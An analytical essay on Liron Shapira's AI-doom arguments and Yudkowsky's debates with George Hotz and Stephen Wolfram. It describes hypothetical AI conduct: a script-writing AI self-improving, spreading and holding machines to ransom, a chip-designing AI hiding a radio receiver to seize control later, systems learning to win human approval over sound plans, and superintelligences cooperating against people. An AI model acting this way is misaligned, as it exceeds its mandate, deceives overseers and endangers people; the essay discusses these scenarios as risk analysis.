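# Liron Shapira on Eliezer Yudkowsky's debates with George Hotz and Stephen Wolfram

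## What Shapira has published on the two debates, and how he argues

Liron Shapira is a technology entrepreneur who hosts Doom Debates, a podcast and YouTube show about whether artificial intelligence will destroy humanity. He puts the chance at about even. His reasons come largely from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Yudkowsky has argued for two decades that people would not survive if someone built superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. Shapira recalls in *Liron Debunks The Most Common "AI Won't Kill Us" Arguments* that he began reading Yudkowsky in 2007.

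In two of his public debates, Yudkowsky faced well-known technologists who doubted his conclusion. George Hotz is a hacker who unlocked the iPhone as a teenager and later founded the driver-assistance company comma.ai. Stephen Wolfram is a physicist and computer scientist who created the software Mathematica and the answer engine Wolfram Alpha.

Hotz and Yudkowsky debated for about 90 minutes on the Dwarkesh Podcast on 15 August 2023. Hotz raised challenges and Yudkowsky defended his position, with light moderation from the host, Dwarkesh Patel. A day later, in *Yesterday I debated Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Hotz, writing as geohot (2023), guessed that their real disagreement was over whether advanced AIs will resemble formal systems or "inscrutable weight matrices".

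The Wolfram discussion came out on 11 November 2024 on Machine Learning Street Talk, a podcast about AI research, and ran for more than four hours. It was closer to two people questioning each other than to a formal debate. In *Thoughts after the Wolfram and Yudkowsky discussion*, one listener who shares Yudkowsky's fears wrote that the side-tracks in the first hour were frustrating, but that Wolfram began to ask relevant questions in the second.

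### The record of Shapira's commentary

Shapira has published very little about either event. The only substantial item related to the Hotz debate is a recording of his own debate with Hotz, held in a live audio room on X in August 2023, soon after Hotz debated Yudkowsky. Shapira released the 77-minute recording on 17 June 2024, a week after the first episode of his podcast, Doom Debates. The accompanying notes mention the Yudkowsky debate but contain no opinion of it.

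Shapira has published less on the Wolfram debate. Doom Debates' *Sitemap* for 2024 lists no title with Wolfram's name, although Shapira reacted that year to other Machine Learning Street Talk material, including an interview with the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati. "AI Twitter Beefs #2", an episode released two days after the Wolfram discussion, has Yudkowsky's name in its title but not Wolfram's. No Doom Debates episode title from March to early June 2026 mentions a review of either debate. No such review by Shapira has turned up elsewhere, though he may well have commented briefly in a livestream or a post on X.

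During a livestream on 1 May 2026, the show's producer, Ori, called Hotz's appearance with Yudkowsky "the epic moment". Shapira (2026), in *Who Paid $10,000 to Debate Yudkowsky?*, answered "Right" and returned to the subject in hand, so Ori's verdict could easily be misattributed to him. A talk that Shapira gave in March 2026 to a group hosted by the journalist Claire Berlinski has a chapter headed "Computational Irreducibility and Co-Evolution", and "computational irreducibility" is Wolfram's term. Neither item is an assessment of Yudkowsky's debating, so Shapira's likely view of the exchanges has to be inferred from how he makes the same case himself.

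### From goals to doom

"P(doom)" is a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Shapira put his at 50% by 2040 in a December 2023 interview on Theo Jaffee's podcast. He repeated the figure on the Bayesian Conspiracy podcast in July 2025 and still put it at 50% in an interview in mid-2026. He reissued the Jaffee interview in 2026 as *Who Was Liron Shapira BEFORE Doom Debates?*.

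Shapira starts his argument by defining intelligence as goal-to-action mapping, the skill of finding actions that achieve a given goal. Most possible sequences of actions lead nowhere in particular, and it is hard to find the few that end in a profitable company or a moon landing. The notes that Doom Debates published with a July 2024 episode describe this skill as "hitting tiny high-value targets in exponentially-large search spaces". The definition doesn't require consciousness, malice or a humanlike mind.

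Shapira uses the outcome pump, a thought experiment from a 2007 essay by Yudkowsky, to show where such a skill could lead. The pump is an imaginary device that brings about any outcome described to it, by whatever means are available. In Yudkowsky's story, a man asks it to get his mother away from a burning building, and a gas main explodes and throws her body clear. His request left out almost everything he cared about. In the Jaffee interview, Shapira used the pump to mark an upper limit, a perfect goal-to-action mapper that always names the action with the highest possible chance of success. No physical computer could reach that limit, but Shapira is confident that there is a great deal of room between it and human beings.

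He gave Jaffee two reasons. First, a physicist could explain relativity to an educated person of 1800 in understandable steps, so the century it took to discover reflects slow human searching more than the difficulty of the idea. Second, evolution produced human intelligence with a modest amount of genetic information, a few steps away from the other apes, under constraints such as the width of the birth canal. If blind selection could do this with so few changes, Shapira reasons, engineers who know roughly where to look should be able to go further. The evolutionary argument is suggestive at best, because it shows that human-level intelligence need not be complicated but leaves open how steeply the difficulty rises beyond that level.

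Shapira's case that a highly capable AI could be dangerous also depends on the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. He made this point to Jaffee without using the name. In a machine that accepts arbitrary goals, he said, the machinery for achieving them is huge, but the statement of the goal is short, perhaps a few sentences of English. An accident or a hacker that changes those sentences redirects the whole machine. He concluded that a sufficiently capable and helpful chatbot is only "a few bits of specification" away from one that would end the world.

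Quintin Pope, a machine-learning researcher, attacked this part of the case in a debate with Shapira in October 2023. Pope argued that developers had more or less solved alignment, the problem of getting an AI to pursue what its makers intend. One can accept that intelligence and goals are separable in principle and still expect training on human feedback to produce tolerable goals in practice. According to the notes Doom Debates published with the recording, Pope's knowledge of machine learning forced Shapira to update his views. Shapira's P(doom) is still the same as it was in 2023, however.

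The next step is instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different goals will seek the same means, such as resources and staying switched on. Shapira gave Jaffee the example of asking an AI for a computer script that makes money. A weak system writes a mediocre website. A very strong one would find that a program makes more money if it improves itself, spreads to other machines and holds some of them to ransom. The user never asked for any of this, but it follows from taking the request seriously and searching widely for ways to fulfill it.

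Self-improvement is the most important of these shared means because it leads to foom, a very fast rise in AI ability driven by AI improving AI. Shapira regards this as close to a matter of logic, something one could diagram on a whiteboard. He reasons that anything better than people at achieving goals will see that becoming more capable helps with nearly all of them. When Jaffee asked why humans have not done the same, Shapira answered that people cannot easily upgrade their brains, and that building AI is their slow version of self-improvement.

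The whiteboard argument establishes a motive, but whether a system could act on it depends on chips, experiments and how quickly returns diminish. Shapira granted that hardware bottlenecks or some unforeseen fact of complexity theory could prove him wrong. A listener to his show made a related objection in June 2024, writing that a brilliant football coach is an excellent goal-to-action mapper but would still lose with a team of chimpanzees. Shapira's money-making script answers this only partly, because software can seize other computers without anyone's cooperation but can't as easily run power plants and chip factories that way.

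Shapira's last premise is that alignment research is losing a race with AI capabilities. He told Jaffee that it falls further behind with every month that passes without a breakthrough. He has no faith in building a system just short of the dangerous level and holding it there, because nobody knows where that level is and a small change or a theft could push the system past it.

### Where the number comes from

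None of these steps yields 50% by calculation. Jaffee raised the physicist David Deutsch's jibe that people arrive at a P(doom) by picking a number between zero and one, not too close to either end. Shapira replied that anyone who has to make a decision needs a single number, however rough. He gave his own range as 10% to 90%, which he said reflects quite different possible futures, such as one in which governments coordinate to stop AI development and another in which companies race ahead until an AI fooms.

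He then turned to very low estimates. Few people, he said, would defend a P(doom) of 0.01%, because that would mean less than one chance in ten thousand that foom is real and fatal. Once they admit that 0.01% is too low, they have accepted that such estimates can be wrong in a meaningful way, and the only remaining disagreement is over how high the number should be. This argument works well against someone who thinks the question is meaningless, but it gives no reason to prefer 50% to 10%, and Shapira does not claim that it does. He was content to let Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, keep his estimate of 10%.

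Jaffee also pointed out that the world has lived with nuclear weapons for eighty years despite gloomy estimates. Shapira calculated that at a 1% annual risk, the chance of getting through eighty years is 0.99 to the power of 80, or about 45%, so survival is about as likely as a coin landing heads. The arithmetic is right, and survival is only weak evidence against the 1% figure. But the nuclear estimate also rests on a record of near misses, such as the Cuban Missile Crisis, which Shapira cited, while his AI estimate relies far more on theory.

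He told Jaffee that he lowers his estimate slightly each time an AI masters something new without fooming. He would revise it substantially only if an AI became a better chief executive and general problem-solver than any human and still did not foom. In 2023 he took comfort from GPT-4's inability to write a script that would set up a profitable web business unaided, and thought GPT-5 might manage it. By March 2026 he was saying that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had raised his own productivity by 700%. That comfort has mostly gone, but no foom has occurred either. His unchanged estimate of 50% fits his stated rule, since the first development should raise it and the second should lower it. One difficulty with the rule is that the observation that would change his mind most could come only when he expects to be dead already.

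### Differences with Yudkowsky

Shapira could hardly find a large disagreement to explain the gap between his P(doom) of 50% and Yudkowsky's, which Jaffee gave as 99.5%. When asked for concrete differences, he named Yudkowsky's confidence that dogs are not conscious, and an old article on when not to use probabilities, about which he had no settled opinion. He said of the core argument for doom, "I do pretty much buy it all."

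Shapira and Yudkowsky differ in how much they trust Yudkowsky's theory, which holds that AI companies are attempting something like a perpetual motion machine. Shapira reads 99.5% as the probability if the theory is right. He supposed that even Yudkowsky would concede a percentage point or two for the chance that it is wrong, and he himself allows much more. He described his own understanding as undergraduate-level compared with Yudkowsky's, and said that Yudkowsky had given him a good answer whenever he pressed him on a detail.

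He also said that he expected to move toward Yudkowsky's view over time. He noticed that this was odd, because a consistent reasoner who expects to be persuaded should move at once, but he was "not comfortable" doing so. Given this deference, Shapira would come to the Hotz and Wolfram debates as a student of one of the speakers, inclined to assume that Yudkowsky has a better answer when a reply looks weak. His agreement is also weaker evidence for Yudkowsky's case than an independent estimate would be.

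For practical purposes, Shapira treats people who put the risk of human extinction from AI at 50% and those who put it at 95% as one camp. He told Jaffee that both groups think humanity will probably or quite possibly die because of AI, and that they would want much the same done about it.

### How he judges a debate

Shapira often uses the word "crux" in his episodes, meaning a point on which a person's conclusion depends. He treats a debate as successful if it finds one, which he considers separate from winning the argument. After debating the economist Robin Hanson in July 2024, he released a 71-minute analysis, which he opened by asking whether the two had isolated their cruxes. He thought they had, and explained why he still believed Hanson was wrong about them.

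The other half of the method is the Ideological Turing Test, which the economist Bryan Caplan named. A person passes by stating an opponent's case so well that the opponent's own side would accept it. Shapira prepared for Hanson by playing Hanson for an hour and a half while a fellow doomer, David Xu, argued for doom against him. He was using the test before the podcast began. *Gödel's Theorem Says Intelligence ≠ Power?* (Shapira, 2025) is a debate with the former quantitative trader Alexander Campbell, recorded in August 2023, the same month as the Hotz debates. In it, Shapira moved from goal-to-action mapping to the outcome pump to the doom argument, and finished with the test. *Doom Debates!* includes a chapter of an April 2026 debate headed "Liron Passes the Ideological Turing Test", which is Shapira's own judgment.

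The test guards against arguing with a caricature, but it doesn't show who is right, and Shapira can build his own theory into the crux he chooses. In his notes on the investor Martin Casado, who sees AI as statistical modelling, Shapira concludes that Casado needs to think in terms of "intelligence" as Shapira defines it. Casado might have said that this definition was what they disagreed about.

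### The $10,000 debate

In May 2026 Shapira moderated a debate between Yudkowsky and an anonymous X user who was billed as the director of an AI lab and known as 47F, from the start of a long random username. 47F had put $10,000 in escrow for about an hour of Yudkowsky's time. Shapira hosted the event on his personal YouTube channel and said it was not a Doom Debates episode. He denied beforehand that Yudkowsky was doing it for the money. As he understood it, Yudkowsky wanted strangers to have a way to show that a debate mattered to them, and had settled on $10,000 as a reasonable threshold.

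47F opened the debate by declaring a forfeit, then interrupted, shouted and swore. A commenter at defenderofthebasic believed that 47F had never intended a real debate and had made the payment hoping to gain a legal means of restricting what Yudkowsky could say about AI companies. There was little to judge by Shapira's standard, because an opponent who will not argue for a position has no crux to find.

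Shapira and Ori went over the reaction in a livestream on 8 May. The chapter headings Shapira published in *Doom Debates!* include "Liron's Jerry Springer Moment", "Why Yud Wore Steampunk" and "Yud Wants Round 2". They show that the spectacle amused him, but not how well he thought Yudkowsky argued.

Others thought that Yudkowsky should have stayed away. *please be serious*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that public figures protect their reputations by choosing carefully whom they appear with, and that Yudkowsky damages the whole AI safety movement when he doesn't. The post conceded that he had seemed sane beside 47F, but objected to the steampunk costume, called him a poor speaker with few credentials, and asked him to keep writing and stop making public appearances. As evidence of his standing, it cited a Reddit poll in which 300 of 571 respondents said that people should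 not take him seriously. A self-selected poll that splits almost evenly is poor support for asking him to give up public appearances. The complaint about how he chooses whom to appear with is harder to dismiss, because a cash threshold screens for money and determination, both of which 47F had.

Shapira drew no such lesson. On his 22 May livestream, he talked about raising another $10,000 to bring Yudkowsky back, saying it would make good content.

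## Hotz's objections, Yudkowsky's replies and Shapira's own debate with Hotz

Hotz began by accepting that an AI could improve itself and that high intelligence could go with almost any goal. But he denied that an AI on a server farm could suddenly become powerful enough to kill everyone with diamond nanobots, the microscopic machines that often appear in Yudkowsky's examples. He called this an extraordinary claim that needed extraordinary evidence. Yudkowsky replied that his argument didn't require a sudden rise, only a wide enough gap in ability between AIs and people, and asked Hotz how wide a gap would be fatal. For much of the next hour and a half, Hotz attacked parts of the scenario that Yudkowsky considered inessential to his argument.

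Shapira also debated Hotz later that month, but no transcript of their debate has turned up, so the written record doesn't show where they agreed or disagreed, or whether Shapira commented on Yudkowsky's performance. He answered similar objections elsewhere, mostly in his interview with Jaffee four months later, but not in reply to Hotz.

### Whether timing decides the question

Hotz argued that the speed of progress determines whether people can respond to it. He thought an economy that doubles every few decades is mostly a good thing, and he wanted to know what rate would be too fast. Slow progress, he argued, would give researchers time to solve alignment and give everyone else AIs to defend themselves with. Politicians would also need a date, since a danger one year away calls for different measures from one a thousand years away. He did not expect superintelligence within ten years.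 According to *George Hotz vs Eliezer Yudkowsky AI Safety Debate*, a summary on the forum LessWrong, he thought AI would surpass people at everything in 15 to 50 years.

When Yudkowsky asked how he could know, Hotz cited his 2015 prediction that self-driving cars were more than ten years away. This was weak evidence, because driverless taxis were already carrying passengers in Phoenix and San Francisco by the time of the debate.

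Yudkowsky said the endpoint is much easier to foresee than the date or the order in which abilities will arrive. Hotz wanted a date so that people would know when to shut AI down, but Yudkowsky thought nobody would recognise the moment just before a dangerous system appeared. Yudkowsky laughed at the idea that extra time would produce a solution to alignment. He said he had seen the people working on it and they were not going to solve it.

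His reply counts against any plan that relies on a forecast, but it doesn't show that thirty more years would be worth nothing. *Some thoughts on George Hotz vs Eliezer Yudkowsky*, another LessWrong post, agrees with Hotz that timelines matter. It criticises him for never dealing with the difficulty of predicting the date, and for treating ignorance of it as a reason to think it was decades off, when ignorance is no better evidence for a late date than for an early one.

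Shapira gives timing more weight than Yudkowsky did. When Jaffee asked what might persuade him that the risk was lower than he thought, Shapira imagined that everyone was still alive in 2060. His first explanation was that progress had been slow, perhaps slow enough for alignment research to succeed. He said he would be convinced that humanity was safe for a couple of decades if AI companies really needed data centres a thousand times larger, or ideally a million times larger. He doubted that they did, because one existing data centre might be enough once someone found better methods. He put his P(doom) at 60% or perhaps 70% by 2060, and said that survival past that date would start to undermine his assumptions. He therefore agrees with Hotz that slow progress would make people safer, but does not accept that progress will be slow.

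Shapira still holds that premise just as strongly. In September 2023, the month after he debated Hotz, he argued with a group of "effective accelerationists", who want AI development to go faster. The notes to Doom Debates' *I Debated Beff Jezos and His "e/acc" Army* (2025) describe doom as "extremely likely" and imminent, which is stronger than his 50% estimate supports. At a conference in Berkeley in June 2026, he defended three claims against a series of challengers, the first being that "Godlike ASI" (artificial superintelligence) is coming soon (Shapira, *Will AI Actually Destroy Humanity?*, 2026).

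Hotz's ten years end in August 2033, but some forecasters have taken much earlier dates seriously. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, depicts superintelligence arriving by the end of 2027. Shapira's notes to the Berkeley debates cite it on timelines.

### Whether AI will foom

Hotz said he had come to argue against a foom within ten years. He argued that computing power is expensive and that thought alone can't replace data. His example was AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, which learned from known structures rather than deriving shapes from quantum theory. Yudkowsky answered that an AI needn't solve quantum theory to kill people, and that AlphaFold had made its predictions from past data, with no new experiments. Both descriptions of AlphaFold are accurate. It shows that a better method can extract a great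 deal from old results, but it needed a large stock of them.

Shapira's example of relativity, which he gave Jaffee to show how slowly people search for ideas, is also relevant here. Shapira granted that the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887, which failed to detect the Earth's motion through a supposed ether, had helped physicists. But the experiment had only a few possible outcomes, so a better reasoner could have considered them all in advance. He also argued that people reasoned their way to the Moon although no feedback had trained the human brain to launch rockets. Pope had told him that physics textbooks supplied the training. The relativity example favours Shapira, because an experiment in biology can have a great many possible outcomes, and an AI might have to wait for the laboratory results.

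Hotz also suspected that physics allows little improvement on the human brain. He asked about the Landauer limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. Yudkowsky guessed that the brain uses about a million times more than this, while Hotz thought it might already be close to the limit. At body temperature the limit is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so a brain running on 20 watts has enough energy to erase about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. By Hotz's figure of 10¹⁶ brain operations a second, that is nearly 700,000 erasures for each operation. If an operation needs one erasure, Yudkowsky's guess is about right. If it needs a hundred, the brain still uses several thousand times the minimum. Hotz was wrong about how close the brain is to the limit, but the calculation doesn't show how quickly anyone could build machines that approach it.

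Yudkowsky mainly answered that foom is not a crux for him, because a slower rise would lead to the same outcome. He said he had stopped talking about AIs rewriting their own code because people found it hard to believe and he no longer needed it. Hotz repeatedly took this as agreement that foom would not happen, and Yudkowsky corrected him each time, including in the closing statements.

*Some thoughts on George Hotz vs Eliezer Yudkowsky* criticizes both men for passing over foom too quickly, and Yudkowsky for treating it as if there were no disagreement about it. The second criticism is a little unfair, since Yudkowsky kept insisting that he disagreed. But he could have spent ten minutes defending foom, and Hotz, who had prepared for exactly that argument, would have had to answer it.

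Shapira, who thinks foom follows almost from logic alone, would probably have defended it, but his case for doom doesn't depend entirely on it. In a July 2024 debate with the software engineer Tilek Mamutov, he argued, as Yudkowsky had against Hotz, that doom doesn't require foom. He cited the alignment researcher Paul Christiano's scenario of gradual doom, which Doom Debates describes as a slower version that needs no "Yudkowskian" foom.

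### How a superhuman agent would win

Hotz pressed Yudkowsky for the details of the catastrophe. Yudkowsky was reluctant to lead with nanotechnology because it loses part of an audience, but he said that a superintelligence would of course use it. He held up a copy of *Nanosystems*, K. Eric Drexler's textbook on molecular machines. Hotz replied that designing nanobots is a hard search problem. Yudkowsky asked why it would be hard for a superintelligence, Hotz answered that Yudkowsky couldn't design them, and they repeated these arguments for several minutes.

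Hotz said that Covid had not come close to killing everyone and that it would be hard to do so with a bioweapon. Yudkowsky agreed that killing literally every person that way would be difficult, and preferred not to discuss better methods. When Hotz said that humanity had been through worse, Yudkowsky asked whether it had ever fended off an alien invasion.

Yudkowsky's underlying argument is that one can predict who will win without predicting how. Anyone can predict that Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human, will beat a human opponent, even though nobody can list the moves it will make. Hotz brought up the 1999 match in which Garry Kasparov beat a large team of people who voted on each move over the internet. Hotz thought the team would have won easily with more practice. Yudkowsky replied that no group of people could beat Stockfish 15, however long they practised.

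Hotz could have said more about how chess differs from the world. In chess both players start with equal forces, the rules are fixed and skill decides nearly everything. A superintelligence would start with few forces, in a world where luck, factories and people's cooperation matter too. Stockfish shows that a large advantage in skill is decisive when the outcome depends on skill. The two men disagreed about how far that describes a conflict between AIs and people.

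Hotz's one concrete defence was software mathematically proven to be free of whole classes of error. No attacker, however intelligent, can exploit a flaw that isn't there. He admitted that he had tried the method and run into many problems. Commenters on *George Hotz vs Eliezer Yudkowsky AI Safety Debate* added that real chips do not behave exactly as the proofs assume, and that an AI shut out of the software could attack physically.

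Shapira sees the difficulty of following a superhuman plan as part of the danger. Jaffee suggested to him that checking a plan is easier than making one. Shapira agreed that this holds for protein folding, where a computer can quickly test a proposed answer, but did not think it would hold for a plan to be carried out in the world. He imagined an AI handing someone a hundred lines of complicated code and asking whether it made sense, and the person replying, "Uh, I think so." A system that learns from such approval learns to win approval rather than to make good plans.

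This is a better answer to Hotz than nanobots because it explains why people might approve the fatal plan, but it still assumes that the plan exists. *Some thoughts on George Hotz vs Eliezer Yudkowsky* criticizes both debaters for accepting that people can't predict a superhuman agent and then speculating at length about its strategy.

### Whether AIs would fight one another

Hotz's most original objection was that AIs have no reason to form a single side. People fight wars against other people, so he saw no reason to expect a war of humans against machines. Yudkowsky replied that if people are planets in their ability to think, some AIs will be moons that can help them, but others will be suns, and no number of planets and moons adds up to a sun. He expected the suns to work together, because sufficiently intelligent agents would see that fighting wastes resources and find a way to agree.

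Hotz answered with the prisoner's dilemma, a standard problem in the theory of games. Suppose that two AIs, A and B, have agreed to divide the world's resources and leave each other alone. Each can keep the pact or betray it, with these gains:

| | B keeps the pact | B betrays |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the pact** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| **A betrays** | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

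If B keeps the pact, A gets 5 by betraying and only 3 by keeping it. If B betrays, A gets 1 by betraying and nothing by keeping it. A does better by betraying either way, and so does B. So both betray and get 1, although both could have had 3.

The result changes if each AI sends a program to play for it and each program can read the other before it moves. Suppose A sends a program that keeps the pact if the other program is an exact copy of itself and betrays otherwise. If B sends the same program, both get 3. If B sends any other program, A's program betrays and B gets at most 1, so B does best by sending the copy.

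A more flexible program keeps the pact whenever it can prove that the other program will too. Two such programs will keep the pact with each other, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. Under the theorem, a formal system that can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" can also prove S. Here, S is "both programs keep the pact". A proof of S would make both programs keep the pact, so the theorem's condition holds. A proof therefore exists, and both programs act on it once they have searched far enough. Yudkowsky mentioned none of this in the debate, and said only that superintelligences would have strong reasons to find a solution and would be able to.

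Hotz made his name by breaking into locked devices, and he doubted that an AI could trust any code it was shown. Handing over real code creates a security risk, and each side has a reason to hand over false code. B can show the cooperative program but run one that defects, which gets B 5 and A nothing. If both do this, each gets 1. Choosing between honest and false code is therefore the same dilemma as the original game, with the same four payoffs.

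Commenters on *George Hotz vs Eliezer Yudkowsky AI Safety Debate* tried to repair the scheme. One proposed that the AIs keep their own code secret and send simple negotiating programs to a neutral arena, which would reveal only the verdict. That removes the security risk. But when another commenter asked what would make the AIs obey the verdict, the reply was essentially that they would benefit if they all did.

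Hardware checks are more promising. Phones already hold secret keys in a chip that the main software can't read, and a similar chip could report which AI a machine is running. Another commenter suggested sending a rival a program designed to take ten seconds on a known chip. If simulating that chip would take at least twenty seconds, an answer after ten and a half shows that the program ran on the real chip, unless the rival has secretly built a faster one.

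Even imperfect checks could deter cheating. Suppose a check exposes false code with probability *d*, and an honest AI betrays any rival it exposes. A cheat facing an honest AI then expects 5(1 − *d*) + 1*d*, or 5 − 4*d*, compared with 3 for being honest. Cheating is the worse choice once *d* is above one half. Hotz was right that reading code is not enough, but his claim that cooperation between such AIs is impossible goes much further. Yudkowsky's confidence that they would cooperate also goes beyond what he showed in the debate.

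Late in the debate, Hotz said they had found the whole crux. He argued that AIs able to guarantee one another's behaviour would have solved alignment, and asked whether people would be safe if alignment had no solution. Yudkowsky replied that a superintelligence could of course solve it. That answer is consistent with his pessimism, because people have to solve alignment before superintelligence arrives, and they may fail even if a superintelligence could succeed.

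Whether AIs could cooperate with each other was a crux for Hotz, but Yudkowsky's conclusion didn't depend on it. As *Some thoughts on George Hotz vs Eliezer Yudkowsky* points out, AIs that fail to cooperate with each other are not necessarily friendly to people, and even without an unbreakable pact they might negotiate better than people do. In his closing argument, Yudkowsky compared the hope of playing superintelligences off against each other to a perpetual motion machine with many gears. If none of the superintelligences wants people to survive, he said, no clever arrangement of them will produce that result.

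Hotz also thought that people would be low on an AI's list of targets, because he would fight back and an AI that wanted matter could take Jupiter first. He guessed that AIs would not come for the Earth for about a thousand years. The summary in *George Hotz vs Eliezer Yudkowsky AI Safety Debate* gives 649 years as the time robots would need to use up the Moon, Mars, Mercury, Jupiter's moons and the asteroid belt, which together come to 1.44 × 10²⁴ kilograms. It assumes that the robots start with the 1.1 × 10¹⁵ kilograms of material that people now use and double it every five years. The arithmetic is wrong, because that growth takes about 30 doublings, or roughly 150 years. Hotz's thousand years would require a doubling time of about 33 years, which is slower than the human economy's growth today.

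A commenter observed that waste heat might slow the dismantling of planets, but thought the Earth's living matter could be worth taking first because it would allow such fast growth. When Patel asked what would stop the AIs from returning for people later, Hotz called that a problem for future generations. With that answer, Hotz came close to accepting Yudkowsky's conclusion and disputing only its timing.

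Shapira has rejected the idea that people will have AIs of their own to protect them. He has also rejected Buterin's proposal to speed up defensive technology, telling Jaffee that an AI able to solve problems in general has no boundary confining it to defence. This objection might not apply to a narrower tool. The LessWrong summary suggests AIs without lasting memory or outside communications, and a commenter gave the example of one that only designs computer chips and never learns what they are for. Another commenter answered that a superintelligence could hide a radio receiver in the chip and use it to take control later.

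The second idea is that competition will keep AIs in order. Kelvin Santos, a guest in June 2024, expected economic competition to keep AIs roughly aligned and thought they would uphold property rights that people could share in. Doom Debates calls such scenarios "wishful thinking", much less likely than a first uncontrollable AI that sees how helpless people are. Two years later, Shapira's third claim in Berkeley was that "the equilibrium is lethal" even with aligned AI. If he means that competition among AIs would squeeze people out, then he sees Hotz's world of warring machines as another route to doom and doesn't need Yudkowsky's prediction that the machines will unite.

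### What other listeners made of the debate

Hotz had prepared good responses to Yudkowsky's standard arguments, which made the first half of the debate better. He was much less prepared in the second half, especially on cooperation, where he asserted that the problem was insoluble and did not address the ways around it. He also tended to change the subject after Yudkowsky's first answer, even when that answer was weak enough to be worth pursuing.

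This habit frustrated the technology writer Daniel Miessler, who complained in *Thoughts on the Eliezer vs. Hotz AI Safety Debate* (2023) that the two men never isolated their disagreements. He wanted them to find one, state their positions, hear a rebuttal and decide whether they had settled it before moving on. Shapira looks for cruxes in much the same way. Miessler thought Hotz lost, partly because his argument was hard to identify. He found Yudkowsky convincing on why AIs would acquire goals.

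Even so, Miessler thought Yudkowsky had overlooked how rarely anything difficult works the first time. He imagined someone using an early AI agent to hire a swarm of drones for a public killing, followed by dozens of copycat attacks and then emergency laws. Public failures like these might warn people and give them some time. Hotz never made this argument for having time, and it would have been harder to dismiss than his forecast because it doesn't require a date.

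*Some thoughts on George Hotz vs Eliezer Yudkowsky* is less favorable to Yudkowsky. It says that Hotz treated the possibility that things will turn out well as a certainty, but also that Yudkowsky argued without much skill and probably did not change Hotz's views. A commenter on the LessWrong summary considered both central arguments weak. The commenter asked why Yudkowsky, who is good at explaining things, had not given a better explanation if aligning today's kind of AI is as plainly hopeless as perpetual motion.

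## Wolfram's objections, Yudkowsky's replies and Shapira's answers to similar points

Hotz assumed that AIs would have goals. Wolfram asked what it means for a machine to be smart, to want something or to do something bad, and he kept returning to his theory of what computation can and can't predict. Yudkowsky had less patience for definitions. MIRI (2025), the institute he co-founded, noted that he dislikes even the phrase "AI risk", because if an asteroid were heading straight for Earth, "we wouldn't call that asteroid risk".

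Shapira has no known review of the conversation, but he has answered similar objections from other people, including once when someone raised Wolfram's theory by name.

### Rule 30

Wolfram's favourite illustration of his theory is Rule 30, a tiny program he began studying in the 1980s. It starts with a row of cells, each either 0 or 1, and works out the next row from it. Each new cell depends on the cell directly above it and on that cell's two neighbours:

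new cell = left XOR (centre OR right)

OR gives 1 if at least one of its inputs is 1, and XOR gives 1 if exactly one is. Starting from a single 1 in an endless row of 0s, the first four rows are:

```
      1
    1 1 1
  1 1 0 0 1
1 1 0 1 1 1 1
```

The centre column begins 1, 1, 0, 1 and continues with no visible pattern. In 2019, Wolfram offered prizes for solving problems about this column. At the time, nobody knew a way to find its millionth cell much faster than working through the rows. Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if no method can find its outcome much faster than running it. He believes the centre column is an example, and he offered the prizes because nobody had proved it.

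Other parts of the same pattern are easy to predict. From the third row on, every row begins with 110, and the fourth cell alternates between 0 and 1. It is therefore possible to tell without running the program that the fourth cell of the millionth row is a 1. Wolfram calls such exceptions pockets of reducibility.

### What irreducibility implies about AI

If an AI's workings are irreducible, people can't be sure what it will do until they run it. That makes AI more dangerous, especially if a single bad run could be fatal. Wolfram accepts that irreducibility limits what people can guarantee. In an interview quoted in *Steven Wolfram on AI Alignment*, Joe Walker asked him whether irreducibility made a mathematical definition of alignment impossible, and he said yes. But he went on to describe a different difficulty, which is that people disagree about values. If someone proposes that AIs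 should be like people, others immediately object that people have all kinds of problems. That disagreement would remain even if every computation were reducible.

If the outside world is irreducible, on the other hand, no AI can predict it completely. This limits how far ahead an AI can plan, which counts against the danger. But people face the same limit, and an AI in conflict with them would only have to predict better than they do. It could also correct its plan as it went along. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees by measuring the temperature and responding, without forecasting the weather. Irreducibility would protect people only if defeating them required a long-range forecast that no pocket of reducibility made possible.

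In March 2026, a member of Claire Berlinski's group said that Wolfram's irreducible universe might bear on P(doom). In *Talking AI Doom with Dr. Claire Berlinski & Friends*, Shapira agreed that the universe is irreducible and compared it to three bodies orbiting one another, whose positions in a hundred years can only be found by simulating the whole motion. But he said that irreducibility, as an argument against powerful AI, ends up "proving too much", because by the same reasoning people could never have put tigers in zoos or taken a rocket to Mars. He called the universe "still highly engineerable" and said that people are nowhere near the limit of what engineering can do.

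The tigers are a good reply to anyone who thinks that unpredictability prevents one species from dominating another. Mars is a weaker example, since only robots have gone there, and they went after many failed launches. Earlier in the same talk, Shapira said that people new to rocketry should expect their first rocket to explode. Engineers learned by testing, often in public, which parts of rocketry were predictable. An AI might have to learn by trial and error too, which could give people a warning.

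The participant didn't press the objection. He agreed about the pockets of reducibility and said he had really been wondering whether the development of AI resembles human evolution more than people think. Berlinski couldn't see what that had to do with doom, and the participant admitted that he couldn't either.

Shapira had answered a firmer version of this objection in *I Called Out a16z Partner (Martin Casado) for Downplaying AI Capabilities*, his 2024 reaction to a podcast interview with Martin Casado, the investor who sees AI as statistical modelling. Casado argued that "the only way to simulate the universe is to be the universe", and he expected this to keep AI progress incremental. Shapira replied that intelligence works by noticing structure among the possibilities, which leads to good answers without simulating everything.

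His example was cell biology. Casado had agreed that AI could learn to predict what happens in cells, but compared this to the fluid simulations engineers have run for decades. Shapira answered that simulating a cell that way would take far too much computation, so an AI that predicts one must be "taking a shortcut". He also thought that chaotic physics had little to do with most jobs, and said it didn't explain why an AI couldn't live his own life, which he spends mostly at home in a suburb.

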